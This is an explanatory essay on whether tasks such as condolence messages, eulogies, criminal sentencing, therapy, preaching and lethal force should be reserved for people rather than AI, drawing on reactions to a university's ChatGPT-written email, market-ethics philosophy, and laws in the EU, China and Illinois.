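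### An email about a shooting

In February 2023 a gunman killed three students and injured five at Michigan State University. On 16 February, the Office of Equity, Diversity and Inclusion at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College, in Tennessee, emailed students about the shooting and called on them to come together as a community. Two of the office's deans and a graduate student signed the email. Small print at the bottom described the text as a "paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model", according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023).

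Students were angry, and several explained why in the student newspaper's original report, *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (Perrotta, 2023). Bethanie Stauffer, a recent graduate, saw a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about togetherness "because you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself". Samuel Lu, a student at the college, said it was hard to take the message seriously when the sender had not taken the time to express genuine feelings. Both objected to the lack of effort and what it implied. Laith Kayat, whose sister attended Michigan State, asked for "genuine, human empathy, not a robot", which is closer to an objection that there was no mind behind the message.

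Having no one to hold responsible explains very little of the anger, because humans had signed the email and students could demand an apology from them and get one. One of the deans, Nicole Joseph, apologised the next day and called the use of ChatGPT "poor judgment". A day later, she and her colleague Hasina Mohyuddin stepped back from their posts while the college reviewed what had happened, as The Vanderbilt Hustler reported in *Peabody EDI deans to temporarily step back following ChatGPT crafted message* (2023). They returned in April, according to the Hustler's *Peabody EDI deans Nicole Joseph, Hasina Mohyuddin reinstated after utilizing ChatGPT* (2023).

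People may have objected partly because the email was poor. It mentioned "recent Michigan shootings", although there had been only one, and apart from a single mention of Peabody it could have come from any university. Another student, Jackson Davis, said that universities always put out empty statements and that this one had just stopped pretending otherwise. He would presumably have disliked a bland email from a human too. But a better email would not have satisfied Joseph Sexton, who said it felt wrong "whether ChatGPT provided a single word or the entire spiel". The college's dean, Camilla Benbow, told CBS News that the message had missed the need for "personal connection and empathy".

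The lack of effort is therefore the explanation that fits this case best, followed by the lack of a mind behind the email. But the newspaper quoted only a handful of people, and those who didn't mind the email had less reason to speak to a reporter.

### Objections that survive disclosure

The students could not complain that the office had hidden its use of ChatGPT, because the email disclosed it. But in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, Collins mentions a newlywed who was deeply hurt to discover that her partner had used ChatGPT for his wedding vows. She may have been hurt because he hid it, because he did it, or both. To separate the two, we could ask whether she would still have minded if he had told her beforehand.

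Experiments suggest that many people object to the use of AI in personal messages even when the sender discloses it. Claessens and his colleagues found a penalty even when the user was open about using AI as a helper. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* also found that readers saw clearly labelled messages as less warm. Disclosure removes the deception, but it also tells the recipient that the sender may have made less effort.

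Concealing the use of AI, by contrast, often works. Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar showed people personal messages with different information about who had written them, according to the University of Michigan's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*. Participants who knew that AI had written a message called the sender lazy and insincere, while those who believed that a person had written the same text called the sender genuine and thoughtful. A third group, told nothing about the author, judged the sender as favourably as those who believed a person had written the message. Participants' own use of AI made little or no difference, according to the University of Michigan's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive*.

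People who use AI for personal messages have a reason to hide it, because others think less of those who admit it and usually don't detect it in those who don't. But guilt can discourage them from hiding it. PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* describes five experiments in which people felt guilty when they imagined passing off AI-written birthday cards and love letters as their own.

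Some benefits of machine-written messages also depend on the recipient not knowing that a machine wrote them. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people took part in online conversations designed to make strangers feel close. In emotional conversations, participants felt closer to AI than to human partners, but only when they thought the AI was human, so a company could not offer lonely customers that extra closeness without lying to them.

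Deception matters much less to objections about AI judges, surgeons and weapons. Bigman and Gray told participants that a computer was making the decision, and the participants still objected. Announcing the use of an AI judge would make a court more honest, but it would not satisfy a defendant who wants a human to decide his case.

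## Are there tasks that only a person can rightly do?

People may prefer a human judge because a machine cannot feel or be held responsible, but this doesn't show that it would be wrong to use a machine judge. Philosophers have mostly argued about a related question, whether it is wrong to sell certain things. We can test their arguments by replacing "sold" with "done by a machine" and checking whether the premises are still true.

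Even a successful argument that only a person can rightly do a task would not settle what the law should do. In his 1998 lectures, *What Money Can't Buy*, Sandel warns that a sale can be morally objectionable even though banning it would do more harm than good. Similarly, the law could be wrong to forbid people from letting a machine write an apology, even if doing so is wrong.

### What a good means

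In a 1983 exchange with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin in the New York Review of Books, Walzer says that nobody can distribute goods properly without understanding what they mean to the people concerned. He argues that this meaning determines the right grounds for distribution. Punishment should go to the guilty, for example, and public offices to people with the talent for them. On this view, a society acts unjustly when money or power decides who gets these things.

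The argument is weaker against machines. Walzer asks who receives a good and on what grounds, and a machine that sentenced only guilty people, in proportion to their crimes, would distribute punishment as he thinks it should be distributed. To object, his followers would have to say that part of what punishment means is that a human imposes it. That is hard to establish from tradition, because until recently only humans could act as judges, so we can't tell from history whether people valued having a human judge or just took it for granted.

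Dworkin's objection to Walzer adds to the difficulty. Dworkin pointed out that Americans disagree about how far medical care should depend on ability to pay, and argued that a tradition gives no guidance once people disagree in this way. Walzer replied that people who disagree within a tradition still share much, and that a careful interpreter can distinguish deep accounts of their institutions from shallow ones. Dworkin answered that choosing the better interpretation requires a standard of justice from outside the tradition. American Protestants, who are almost evenly divided over pastors using AI to prepare sermons, share a long tradition of preaching, but the people who shaped it were not thinking about machines. Waldron (1995), in *Money and Complex Equality*, argues that people should question and re-examine what goods mean.

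Walzer's argument does apply if machines make human attention scarce. Suppose courts used machines for most hearings and charged a fee for a human judge. Even if the machines were adequate, wealth would then determine who got a human judge, which is the kind of influence he objects to.

### Different ways of valuing

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is also concerned with what markets do to goods, but she starts from how people value them. Her 1990 article *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* discusses the spread of markets into goods that people used to provide in other ways. Pomona College's *Anderson's criticism of markets*, a course handout, sets out her reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

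1. People value things in different ways, such as by using them, respecting them or loving them.
2. Markets are a good setting for some of these ways of valuing and a bad one for others.
3. Allowing people to trade certain things can make it impossible to value those things in other ways.
4. Freedom requires a wide range of significant options for expressing what one values.
5. Limiting what people may trade can therefore make them freer.

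Anderson's best-known example is paid surrogacy. Sandel (2005), in a lecture on the moral limits of markets, quotes her claim that the contract requires a surrogate to repress any parental love she feels. In Anderson's view, this directs the surrogate's labour away from the bond with the child that pregnancy should promote.

The first two steps carry over to machines easily. People who hand over a task usually value it for its product, which makes sense for a tax return. Caring for a child is different, because part of its purpose is an attachment between the child and the carer. A machine could keep a child safe, fed and amused without providing that attachment, or the child could become attached to something that feels nothing in return.

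The third step is a prediction about people who take no part in the practice, so it needs evidence. In *Markets, repugnance, and externalities*, Krawiec (2022) complains that critics of markets have not supplied any, although laws vary enough between places to allow comparisons. Anderson claims that prostitution makes intimate relationships harder for everyone, and Krawiec quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's reply that people still appear to fall in love in the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden. Krawiec adds that people often arrange contested exchanges in ways that reinforce the values at stake, as with egg "donation" and kidney exchange.

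For personal messages, however, the third step may be more plausible with machines than with money. Once anyone can get a moving letter of condolence from a chatbot, a friend who spends an evening writing his own loses a way to show a widow that he cares, because other people use chatbots. He can still visit her, so the loss is only partial, and nobody has measured how much it matters.

### Bought apologies and wedding toasts

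Sandel makes two arguments against selling certain goods. The first is that a sale may be unfair because poverty can leave the seller with no real choice. This objection does not apply in a society where people bargain under fair conditions.

His second argument is about corruption. Some goods deserve a particular kind of regard, and people who buy and sell them treat them as if they deserved a lower kind. This degrades the good, so the sale is objectionable even when the buyer and seller are equals.

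Sandel places bought apologies and wedding toasts between friendship, which payment destroys, and kidneys, which work just as well when bought. The Tianjin Apology company in China employed lawyers, teachers and social workers to apologise on clients' behalf. His 2012 book, also called *What Money Can't Buy*, describes one website that sold custom-written toasts for $149 and another that sold standard ones for $19.95. Sandel asks whether a couple moved to tears by the best man's speech would care if they found out he had bought it. He thinks such a toast can work, but perhaps only because the couple don't know it was bought.

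Most of the corruption argument still applies when a machine does the work for free. A best man who gets his toast from a chatbot didn't write it, just as one who paid $149 for his didn't. The unfairness argument mostly no longer applies, because no ghostwriter needs the fee and a poor best man can have as good a speech as a rich one.

Military service separates the two arguments more clearly. During the American Civil War, a man drafted into the Union army could hire a substitute, and the industrialist Andrew Carnegie reportedly did so for about $300. One objection is that rich men were paying poorer men to risk their lives for them. Sandel also quotes Rousseau, who thought a state was close to collapse once its citizens preferred to serve with their money rather than in person. Sending a robot instead would answer the first objection, since nobody would risk his life in the draftee's place,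 but not Rousseau's, since the draftee still wouldn't be serving in person. Rousseau's objection would also apply to a juror who asked a chatbot how to vote.

The corruption argument depends on a view of what each good is for, and people disagree about that. Sandel (2013) replies that such judgements are unavoidable. He criticises Roth for accepting repugnance as a social fact without asking which cases are prejudice and which are morally serious. Whether the feeling itself counts as evidence is a separate question. Sandel's view also allows for differences between kinds of speech, since he notes that nobody faults presidents for using speechwriters, because a State of the Union address is not an expression of friendship. By the same reasoning, a machine could draft a minister's budget speech without corrupting anything.

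### Judging by effects

The political philosopher Debra Satz thinks corruption is a poor guide to where markets belong. In Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, she replies to Sandel that a paid carer can be attached to the children she looks after, and that a believer can buy a Bible without thinking its price reflects its worth. She agrees that buying a toast may be tasteless, but says a liberal society gives people "the right to be crude".

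Her own theory, set out in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), identifies four features that make a market "noxious". According to Crooked Timber's *Roth and Satz on repugnant/noxious markets* (2012), two of them concern a market's consequences and two concern the people in it:

- The market has very harmful outcomes for individuals.
- It harms society by undermining the conditions people need to deal with one another as equals.
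- Some participants know very little about the deal, or have little control over it.
- Some participants are much more vulnerable than others, which makes them easy to exploit.

A market with these features is a candidate for regulation, though a ban is not always the best remedy.

We can ask the same four questions about the people a machine affects. Babies, patients with dementia and defendants cannot choose who handles their care or their case, and most know little about how an AI system works. Satz (2023) also counts agency as weak when someone makes a deal on behalf of people who take no part in it. Similarly, a user who has an AI agent send an apology to an unsuspecting friend is making a choice for the friend.

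The answers can change as machines improve. Suppose a sentencing system made fewer mistakes than judges, treated rich and poor alike, and gave every defendant an effective appeal. It might pass Satz's tests, and might even do better on them than human judges if those judges were harsher on the poor. Under Sandel's argument, it would still be wrong to use the system if only a person can properly condemn another person. An accurate system could also fail Satz's tests if neither defendants nor officials could understand it, because citizens might then lose the ability to challenge those with power over them, which Satz counts as a harm to society.

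The two approaches can also conflict the other way round. Few people see anything sacred in checking claims for housing benefit, so automating it corrupts nothing. But if the machine wrongly stopped payments to thousands of poor tenants who did not know how to appeal, the automation would fail all four of Satz's tests.

Satz objects to selling votes on the grounds that voters would be trading something they do not fully own as individuals. A judge's power to sentence people isn't her personal property either, which raises the question of whether she, or the state, may hand it to a machine.

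### Acting in the community's name

Arguments about public office developed partly in response to private prisons. For-profit companies held more than 85,000 American inmates by 1998, according to Sandel's lectures that year. Critics often ask whether such prisons are cheaper or crueller than public ones. Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel, in *The Case Against Privatization* (2013), argue that private punishment is wrong even when it is well run. Their argument is roughly this:

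1. Punishment does more than confine people, because it expresses the community's condemnation of a crime.
2. Only someone who acts in the community's name can condemn a person on its behalf.
3. Acting in its name means deferring to the community's view of the public interest, as part of a practice that political officials can continue to guide.
4. A contractor's employees work outside that practice.
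5. What they inflict is therefore not the community's punishment, however humane it is.

A machine has no private opinions or career to protect, and might follow a legislature's instructions more closely than any official. Whether that would satisfy the third premise depends on what deference means. If it means setting aside one's own view, a machine without views cannot defer. But the community may not always need deference in that sense. When a statute fixes the fine for speeding and a computer issues it automatically, most drivers would accept that the state has fined them, because the computer is only carrying out a decision the legislature has already made.

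Most sentences leave more room for discretion, and discretion is central to Chiara Cordelli's argument in *The Privatized State* (2020). She draws on Kant's idea that free and equal people may be bound only by decisions made in the name of all of them, because any other decision subjects them to somebody's private will. Laws never settle every case, so the people who apply them must make new decisions about what others owe or may receive. Private contractors make many such decisions without proper authority to act for everyone. Cordelli concludes that extensive privatisation undermines a government's legitimacy, even if the services are good.

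A sentencing system that weighs an offender's remorse against his record also makes decisions that no legislator has made. If a company trained the system, those decisions partly reflect the company's choices, and the defendant is subject to a private will, much as Cordelli describes. Her objection would be weaker if a public body had built the system and the legislature had approved its criteria, so her argument, when applied to machines, is mainly about who controls them.

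Having an official sign each decision may not be enough. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for an AI tool to recommend rulings on unemployment claims, using hearing transcripts and documents. The aim was to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each recommendation and sign it if she agreed. Disagreeing would take more work, because she would have to revise the document, and it would lead the state agency to investigate the discrepancy. Someone with the proper authority would issue every ruling, but she might not have worked through the reasons for it.

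### Respect, understanding and the right to a human decision

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made a broader claim in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in the program and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy.

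Weizenbaum argued that people understand one another's troubles because they have lived human lives, with bodies, childhoods and losses. A computer learns in a different way, so he thought its understanding of those troubles would always be alien. He also thought that some work, such as therapy, requires respect and understanding between people. He concluded that computers should not do this work, even if they became able to.

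He also argued that computers should not be given tasks that demand wisdom because nobody knew how to make them wise. That objection is about performance, and it has become outdated. People now tend to rate AI's supportive messages above those of humans when they judge the words alone. His claim about respect doesn't depend on the quality of the words, but it also counts against a good deal of human work. A magistrate who deals with a case in three minutes without looking up gives the defendant little respect or understanding.

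*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues more cautiously that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not yet ready to handle and may never be. It rejects the common argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. The "not yet" leaves open whether the objection is to today's machines or to any machine.

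If some decisions do need a person, those affected might have a right to one, and a few laws already provide something of the kind. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible justifications for a general right:

- **Accuracy.** Human decisions might be more accurate across the population. But this supports a human only where humans are in fact better.
- **Participation and reasons.** People have an interest in taking part and in hearing why they lost. But a machine-run process can accept evidence and arguments, and human juries usually give no reasons.
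- **Individual treatment.** The state should make reasoned decisions that fit the individual. But officials also rely on rough categories, and a machine may take more of a person's circumstances into account.
- **Effects on others.** Machine decisions may harm people beyond the case at hand. But so may human ones, and regulators can often address such harms directly.

Huq finds that none of these justifies a general right to a human decision. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, which people could enforce in court. Discussing Huq's article in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese suggests that the public, which now prefers human decisions, may eventually demand AI ones.

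Adam-Prassl (2026), in a paper also called *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed on every aim he examines, from accurate decisions to individual dignity. He argues that putting a human in the loop is no longer enough and wants the law to foster human agency by other means. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose letting individuals challenge AI decisions under a procedure modelled on due process. That would address much of what troubles Satz, because people are less vulnerable to a decision they can contest.

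These scholars mostly disagree about a right that would cover many kinds of decision. Someone could accept Huq's conclusion about loans and welfare payments and still agree with Dorfman and Harel that only a person can pass sentence. Legislators can also create a right without a complete philosophical defence. Shany (2023) finds that people have justified new human rights by relying on broad political support as well as on moral claims and an analysis of the problem.

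### Is the meaning only a convention?

Anderson and Sandel object to some markets partly because of what a sale expresses. Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) illustrates this with a person who starts offering money to a spouse, which might suggest "my time is more important and valuable than yours". Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski call this kind of argument a semiotic objection. It holds that a market is wrong because of the attitude it communicates, even if the market harms, exploits or deceives nobody.

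Brennan and Jaworski (2015) argue in *Markets without Symbolic Limits* that such objections fail. Their first premise is that the meaning of money and markets is a social convention that varies between cultures. In a summary on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Brennan contrasts this with Anderson and Sandel's view that some markets necessarily signal disrespect.

The second premise is that conventions can be harmful. The Fore people of Papua New Guinea used to honour their dead by eating them, which spread kuru, a fatal brain disease. Brennan and Jaworski argue that the Fore had good reason to change what counted as honouring the dead. Similarly, a convention that treats payment for kidneys as disrespectful is harmful if patients die as a result.

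They conclude that people have reason to revise a harmful convention rather than condemn the market. According to a review of their later book, *Markets Without Limits*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they accept that actions have symbolic power, and they allow regulation that protects third parties or prevents unjust exploitation. Their reply therefore does not challenge most of Satz's theory.

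In reply, Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, grants that market symbols vary between cultures and matter less than the benefits of trade, but denies that this defeats the objections, because he thinks they are really about the norms people should follow in dealing with one another. Another reply, *Impure Semiotic Objections to Markets*, argues that the most compelling objections concern messages that cause or involve some further wrong. For instance, a sale that publicly signals that a group is inferior may lead people to treat that group worse.

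Another critic, Anthony Booth, argues that one message does not depend on convention. In Jonker's account of this view, anyone who accepts a market price shows that they accept the comparison it implies, whatever their culture. The equivalent for machines would be that anyone who hands over a task shows they were willing not to do it personally. This is true everywhere, but whether it is insulting still depends on the task and the people involved.

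### A eulogy and a sentence

Suppose a woman has to speak at her father's funeral. She gives an AI system some memories of him, chooses the best of three drafts and reads it aloud. The experiments on AI-written vows and apologies suggest that some mourners would think less of her if they knew.

Brennan and Jaworski's reply is persuasive here because funeral customs vary a great deal. Families in many countries have hired professional mourners, clergy often speak about people they never met, and nobody minds if a daughter reads a poem that someone else wrote. Expecting people to write eulogies themselves also burdens those who are exhausted by grief or find writing difficult. Mourners could come to treat a machine's draft like a borrowed poem, as something the daughter chose because it matched her feelings.

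Two objections would remain after such a change. If she claims to have written every word, she deceives people, which is wrong for ordinary reasons. If she supplies no memories and first reads the text at the lectern, she has not remembered him, which is the purpose of a eulogy. Layman's point about norms explains this better than an appeal to symbolism does.

The reply is less effective for an apology, because the recipient often wants to know whether the sender is sorry, whereas few people at a funeral doubt that the daughter is grieving. A letter that took no effort is weak evidence of remorse in any culture, and a society cannot change that by agreeing to interpret such letters more kindly.

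Suppose a machine sentences a burglar to four years in prison and no person reviews the decision. Some of what people would miss, such as the robes and the raised bench, is conventional. If human judges are slower or less consistent, keeping them may leave defendants in prison longer than they should be. Brennan and Jaworski would be right to count that extra time against the convention.

But Brennan and Jaworski's reply does not answer the two main objections to a machine sentencing the burglar, because neither depends on what the sentence communicates. The first is that whoever imprisons him needs the authority to do so, since he has not agreed to the arrangement and cannot walk away from it. Public comfort with machine judges would not by itself supply that authority. The second is that he needs someone who has to answer his claim that the sentence is unjust.

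Neither objection proves that a person must decide the sentence. A legislature could authorise a public system and give every defendant an appeal to a human court, which would address much of Cordelli's and Satz's concerns. Dorfman and Harel could still object that a machine cannot condemn anyone in the community's name. How much that matters depends on whether the condemnation must come from whoever sets the sentence, or whether it is enough that the community made the law and approved the system that applies it. A court could also let the machine recommend a sentence and have a judge decide on it, pronounce it and answer for it, provided the judge had enough time to read the file.

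## Which tasks have laws and institutions reserved for people?

Several governments have already adopted rules that let machines advise on a decision but require a person to make it, as a court would if a machine recommended a sentence and a judge decided it. These rules differ in what they forbid, how much help from machines they allow, and why. Only some would lose their justification if machines became good enough.

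### Courts

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it helps judges research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. The EU's *Recital 61* (2024) bases this on the importance of a fair trial and the risks of "potential biases, errors and opacity". It also says that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Suppliers and users of these systems have extra duties, including human oversight. AI used for purely administrative work, such as anonymising judgments or handling messages between court staff, is not classed as high-risk.

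A recital is part of a law's preamble. Courts use it to interpret the law's articles, but it creates no duty by itself. None of the Act's prohibitions covers machine judgments, so a member state that wanted a machine to settle small claims would face no explicit EU ban. It would still be subject to the Act's duties for high-risk systems and to national rules on who may act as a judge.

China's Supreme People's Court used firmer language in *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which says AI may not decide any case in a judge's place. The Chinese text applies this rule "whatever level technology reaches", which the official English version renders obscurely as "disregarding technology advancement". Judges may use AI's results only for reference, and whoever decides the case is responsible for the decision. Users may decline the AI's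 help or stop using it at any time.

The same document encourages courts to use AI for most of the work that supports a ruling. AI may help review evidence, find similar cases, draft documents, separate simple cases from complex ones and produce transcripts. It may also warn the court when a ruling differs from rulings in similar cases.

Courts in the Chinese city of Shenzhen had used AI in more than 600,000 cases by June 2026, according to Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reported that in March Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

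The Supreme People's Court is now testing its own AI model in some lower courts and drafting new rules for AI-assisted trials. Its November notice, *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026), describes two meetings at which legislators, scholars, lawyers and officials discussed the draft. They agreed that judges must lead, with technology as an aid, and that courts must not sacrifice quality for efficiency. One speaker wanted some of the wording to leave room for future uses, and another wanted a separate chapter on limits that must not be crossed.

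### Loans, jobs and benefits

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers a much wider range of decisions. Since 2018 it has given people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of the examples in the law's preamble. There are three exceptions:

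- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent to justify an automated decision, the person affected can ask for a human to intervene, give their own side and contest the decision. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application. If the bank can show that it needs automation to enter into such contracts, employees don't have to review every application, but one must be available to an applicant who objects. The law does not reserve such decisions for people, but it gives applicants a right to human intervention on request. This right is much narrower than the general right to a human decision that Huq and others reject.

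Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a bank can't always avoid it by having an employee approve the software's recommendation to refuse credit. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a person's credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score.

### Therapy

Illinois has gone further than the GDPR. In August 2025 its governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals may not let AI do any of the following:

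- make independent therapeutic decisions
- communicate therapeutically with clients
- produce treatment plans or recommendations that the professional has not reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states

Therapeutic communication is defined broadly and includes offering reassurance or empathy to a client in distress. A therapist may use AI to book appointments, process bills, keep notes, look for trends in anonymised data and find other services for a client. If the therapist records or transcribes the session for any of these uses, they must first give the client a written explanation and get the client's agreement. Accepting general terms of use does not count as agreement. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000.

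The law's stated purpose is to protect people from unlicensed or unqualified providers, including "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Mario Treto, who heads the state's licensing department, said that people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals" and not from programs whose responses harm patients, according to Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*. The department's press release, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025), also presents the law as a way to protect the jobs of human therapists. Roth warns about this kind of mixed motive, though the concern for patients may still be sincere.

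Other states set different limits in the same year. Nevada barred companies from offering AI programmed to provide professional mental health care, and from claiming that their AI can provide it. Utah allowed mental health chatbots but required them to disclose that they are not human, and restricted what their operators may do with users' data.

Legal protection doesn't closely match the strength of public objections. Clergy have the highest repugnance score in Friis and Riley's survey, yet the Illinois law exempts religious counselling. Childcare workers come second, and many places protect their work only indirectly, through licensing rules that require a minimum number of adults for each group of children. Officials wrote those rules to keep children safe, mostly before anyone offered machine carers.

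### Preaching and confession

Religious bodies have their own rules. In *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, Leo XIV (2026) asked priests to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with AI, though this was advice and not church law. He compared the brain to a muscle that wastes away without use, but his main reason was that a true homily shares the preacher's faith, and "AI will never be able to share the faith". He added that parishioners want to see the priest's own experience of knowing and loving Christ.

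Confession is more firmly reserved for people. Under the Catholic Church's 1983 Code of Canon Law, only a priest can hear a sacramental confession and grant absolution, so a chatbot could give a penitent good advice but could not absolve them.

In 2019 Kodaiji, a Zen temple in Kyoto, introduced an android preacher called Mindar. It represents Kannon, a figure associated with compassion, and delivers a sermon on the Heart Sutra that people wrote in advance. Tensho Goto, a priest at the temple, said that Buddhism is about following the Buddha's path, not believing in a god, so it doesn't matter if a machine represents it. He and Leo XIV disagree more about what a sermon is for than about what machines can do.

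In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), the pope warns against leaving decisions about employment, credit and public services entirely to systems that know nothing of compassion, mercy or forgiveness. He also worries that nobody will be responsible for such decisions, and that people will find them hard to challenge because they appear neutral. He accepts machines in a supporting role, such as helping people plan and organise the care they give one another.

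On 30 October 2026 the pope told a meeting of AI scientists that "certain decisions must never be delegated", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. He then gave a less strict standard, that decisions affecting human life, freedom and the use of force must remain subject to "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". This could allow a machine to make a decision if a person supervises it properly.

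Leo XIV was more definite about weapons. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he recalled Pope Francis's statement that nobody should ever leave the choice to take a human life to a machine, and urged governments to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons at their meeting in Geneva the following month.

### Weapons

The Geneva meeting was a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. In August, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had urged those states to start negotiating a binding agreement. They called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*). They also warned that advanced technologies were increasing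 the risk to civilians.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The member states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its content and legal status open. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) also attributes the result to opposition from the United States and Russia.

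No treaty specifically requires a human to make the decision to kill, although fully autonomous weapons were the least popular military use of AI in Jungherr and colleagues' survey.

### Which rules would survive better machines?

Officials and religious leaders give three broad kinds of reasons. The first is safety, the concern that a machine may make harmful mistakes. The second is accountability, the requirement that a person answer for the decision. The third is the human character of the act, the view that a machine cannot perform it at all or would wrong somebody by doing so. Several rules and proposals combine these reasons.

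| Rule or proposal | Main stated ground | Would better machines remove the ground? |
|---|---|---|
| EU recital on courts | Safety: bias, errors and opacity | Largely, if the machines could also explain their decisions |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Safety and accountability: errors, discrimination and the chance to contest a decision | Only the part about errors and discrimination |
| Illinois General Assembly's therapy law | Safety: unqualified providers | Yes, if regulators could test and approve them |
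| Supreme People's Court opinion | Accountability: judges answer for rulings | No |
| Leo XIV on homilies | Human character: sharing one's faith | No |
| Call for a treaty on autonomous weapons | Human character and safety: a moral red line and danger to civilians | Only the part about danger to civilians |

The EU recital, the Illinois law and part of Article 22 rest mostly on concerns about how well machines perform. These rules would not lapse if machines improved. For example, Illinois defines a licensed professional as an individual with a state licence, so a chatbot that treated depression better than any therapist would remain illegal until legislators changed the law. Roth and Wang's survey suggests that a ban can also persist without majority support. If chatbots did outperform therapists, however, supporters of the Illinois law would need a different argument, such as protecting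 jobs or the value of a human relationship.

People's high ratings of AI's supportive messages don't show that a chatbot can treat a mental illness, or that it would respond safely to someone who is suicidal. Before lifting a ban based on safety, legislators would want trials that followed patients over months and compared them with patients of human therapists.

More accurate machines would not make anyone accountable, but a legislature could, for example, make a named official answer for a machine's rulings. China's rule excludes even this, because it requires judges to make the decisions as well as answer for them. Its wording is therefore consequence-insensitive, although the court that issued the rule could revise it. Leo XIV raised a related worry in October, warning that legal personhood for AI systems would leave people who are harmed facing "a faceless entity".

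Technical progress is least likely to weaken objections that an act inherently requires a person, but few of these objections have legal force. The pope's request about homilies is advice, and the proposed ban on autonomous weapons is not yet under negotiation. Canon law on confession binds Catholic clergy, but no state enforces it. Such laws may be rare partly because legislators find it easier to agree on preventing harm than on what a sermon or a killing means. For example, a law against machine therapists can win votes from people who fear bad advice and from people who think therapy requires another person, though its text needs to mention only the risk of bad advice.

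### Help with everything but the final act

Most of these rules let machines help as long as a person performs the decisive act. This matches public opinion, as people view AI that helps a worker far more favourably than AI that replaces one. Institutions can save a lot of labour this way and still have a person to hold responsible.

The AI Act uses a similar distinction to decide which systems need less regulation. Under Article 6(3), reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a system can be excluded from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk and does not materially influence a decision. This may apply to systems that perform a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already completed.

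The rules reserve different acts for people. The EU and China reserve the judge's ruling, while Illinois reserves both the conversation with a therapy client and the decision about treatment. A therapist there may approve a treatment plan that AI has drafted, but may not let a chatbot comfort the client between appointments. That restriction fits a concern about untested advice, but it also protects the belief that comforting words come from a human, which Rubin and colleagues found people value.

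An AI system's help can also influence the decision reserved for a person. Suppose a Chinese judge gives a lighter sentence than usual and the system warns that her ruling departs from similar cases. The warning may reveal a mistake or a bribe. But if she has to justify every departure to her superiors, she has a reason to follow the system even when the defendant's circumstances are unusual. The Nevada referee has a similar reason, because disagreeing with a recommendation takes extra work. The judge's right to stop using the AI offers some protection, though she may not feel free to exercise it if she has a heavy caseload.

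The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that simply adding a human to an automated process does not ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* criticises both EU laws for neglecting the quality of human oversight. The AI Act does require suppliers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on the machine. But awareness is of limited use to an official who has five minutes for each file or no authority to overturn the result.

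Reserving the final act for a person also achieves little when the value lies in the preparation. A priest who reads out a homily written by a machine performs the final act but has not done what Leo XIV asked. To meet the pope's concern, a rule would have to cover how the priest prepares the homily, which parishioners cannot see.

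## Does widespread repugnance give a moral reason?

Illinois legislators can defend their ban on machine therapists by citing the risk of bad advice. If that risk disappeared, some people would still find machine therapists repellent. Philosophers disagree about whether that reaction alone is a reason to keep the ban.

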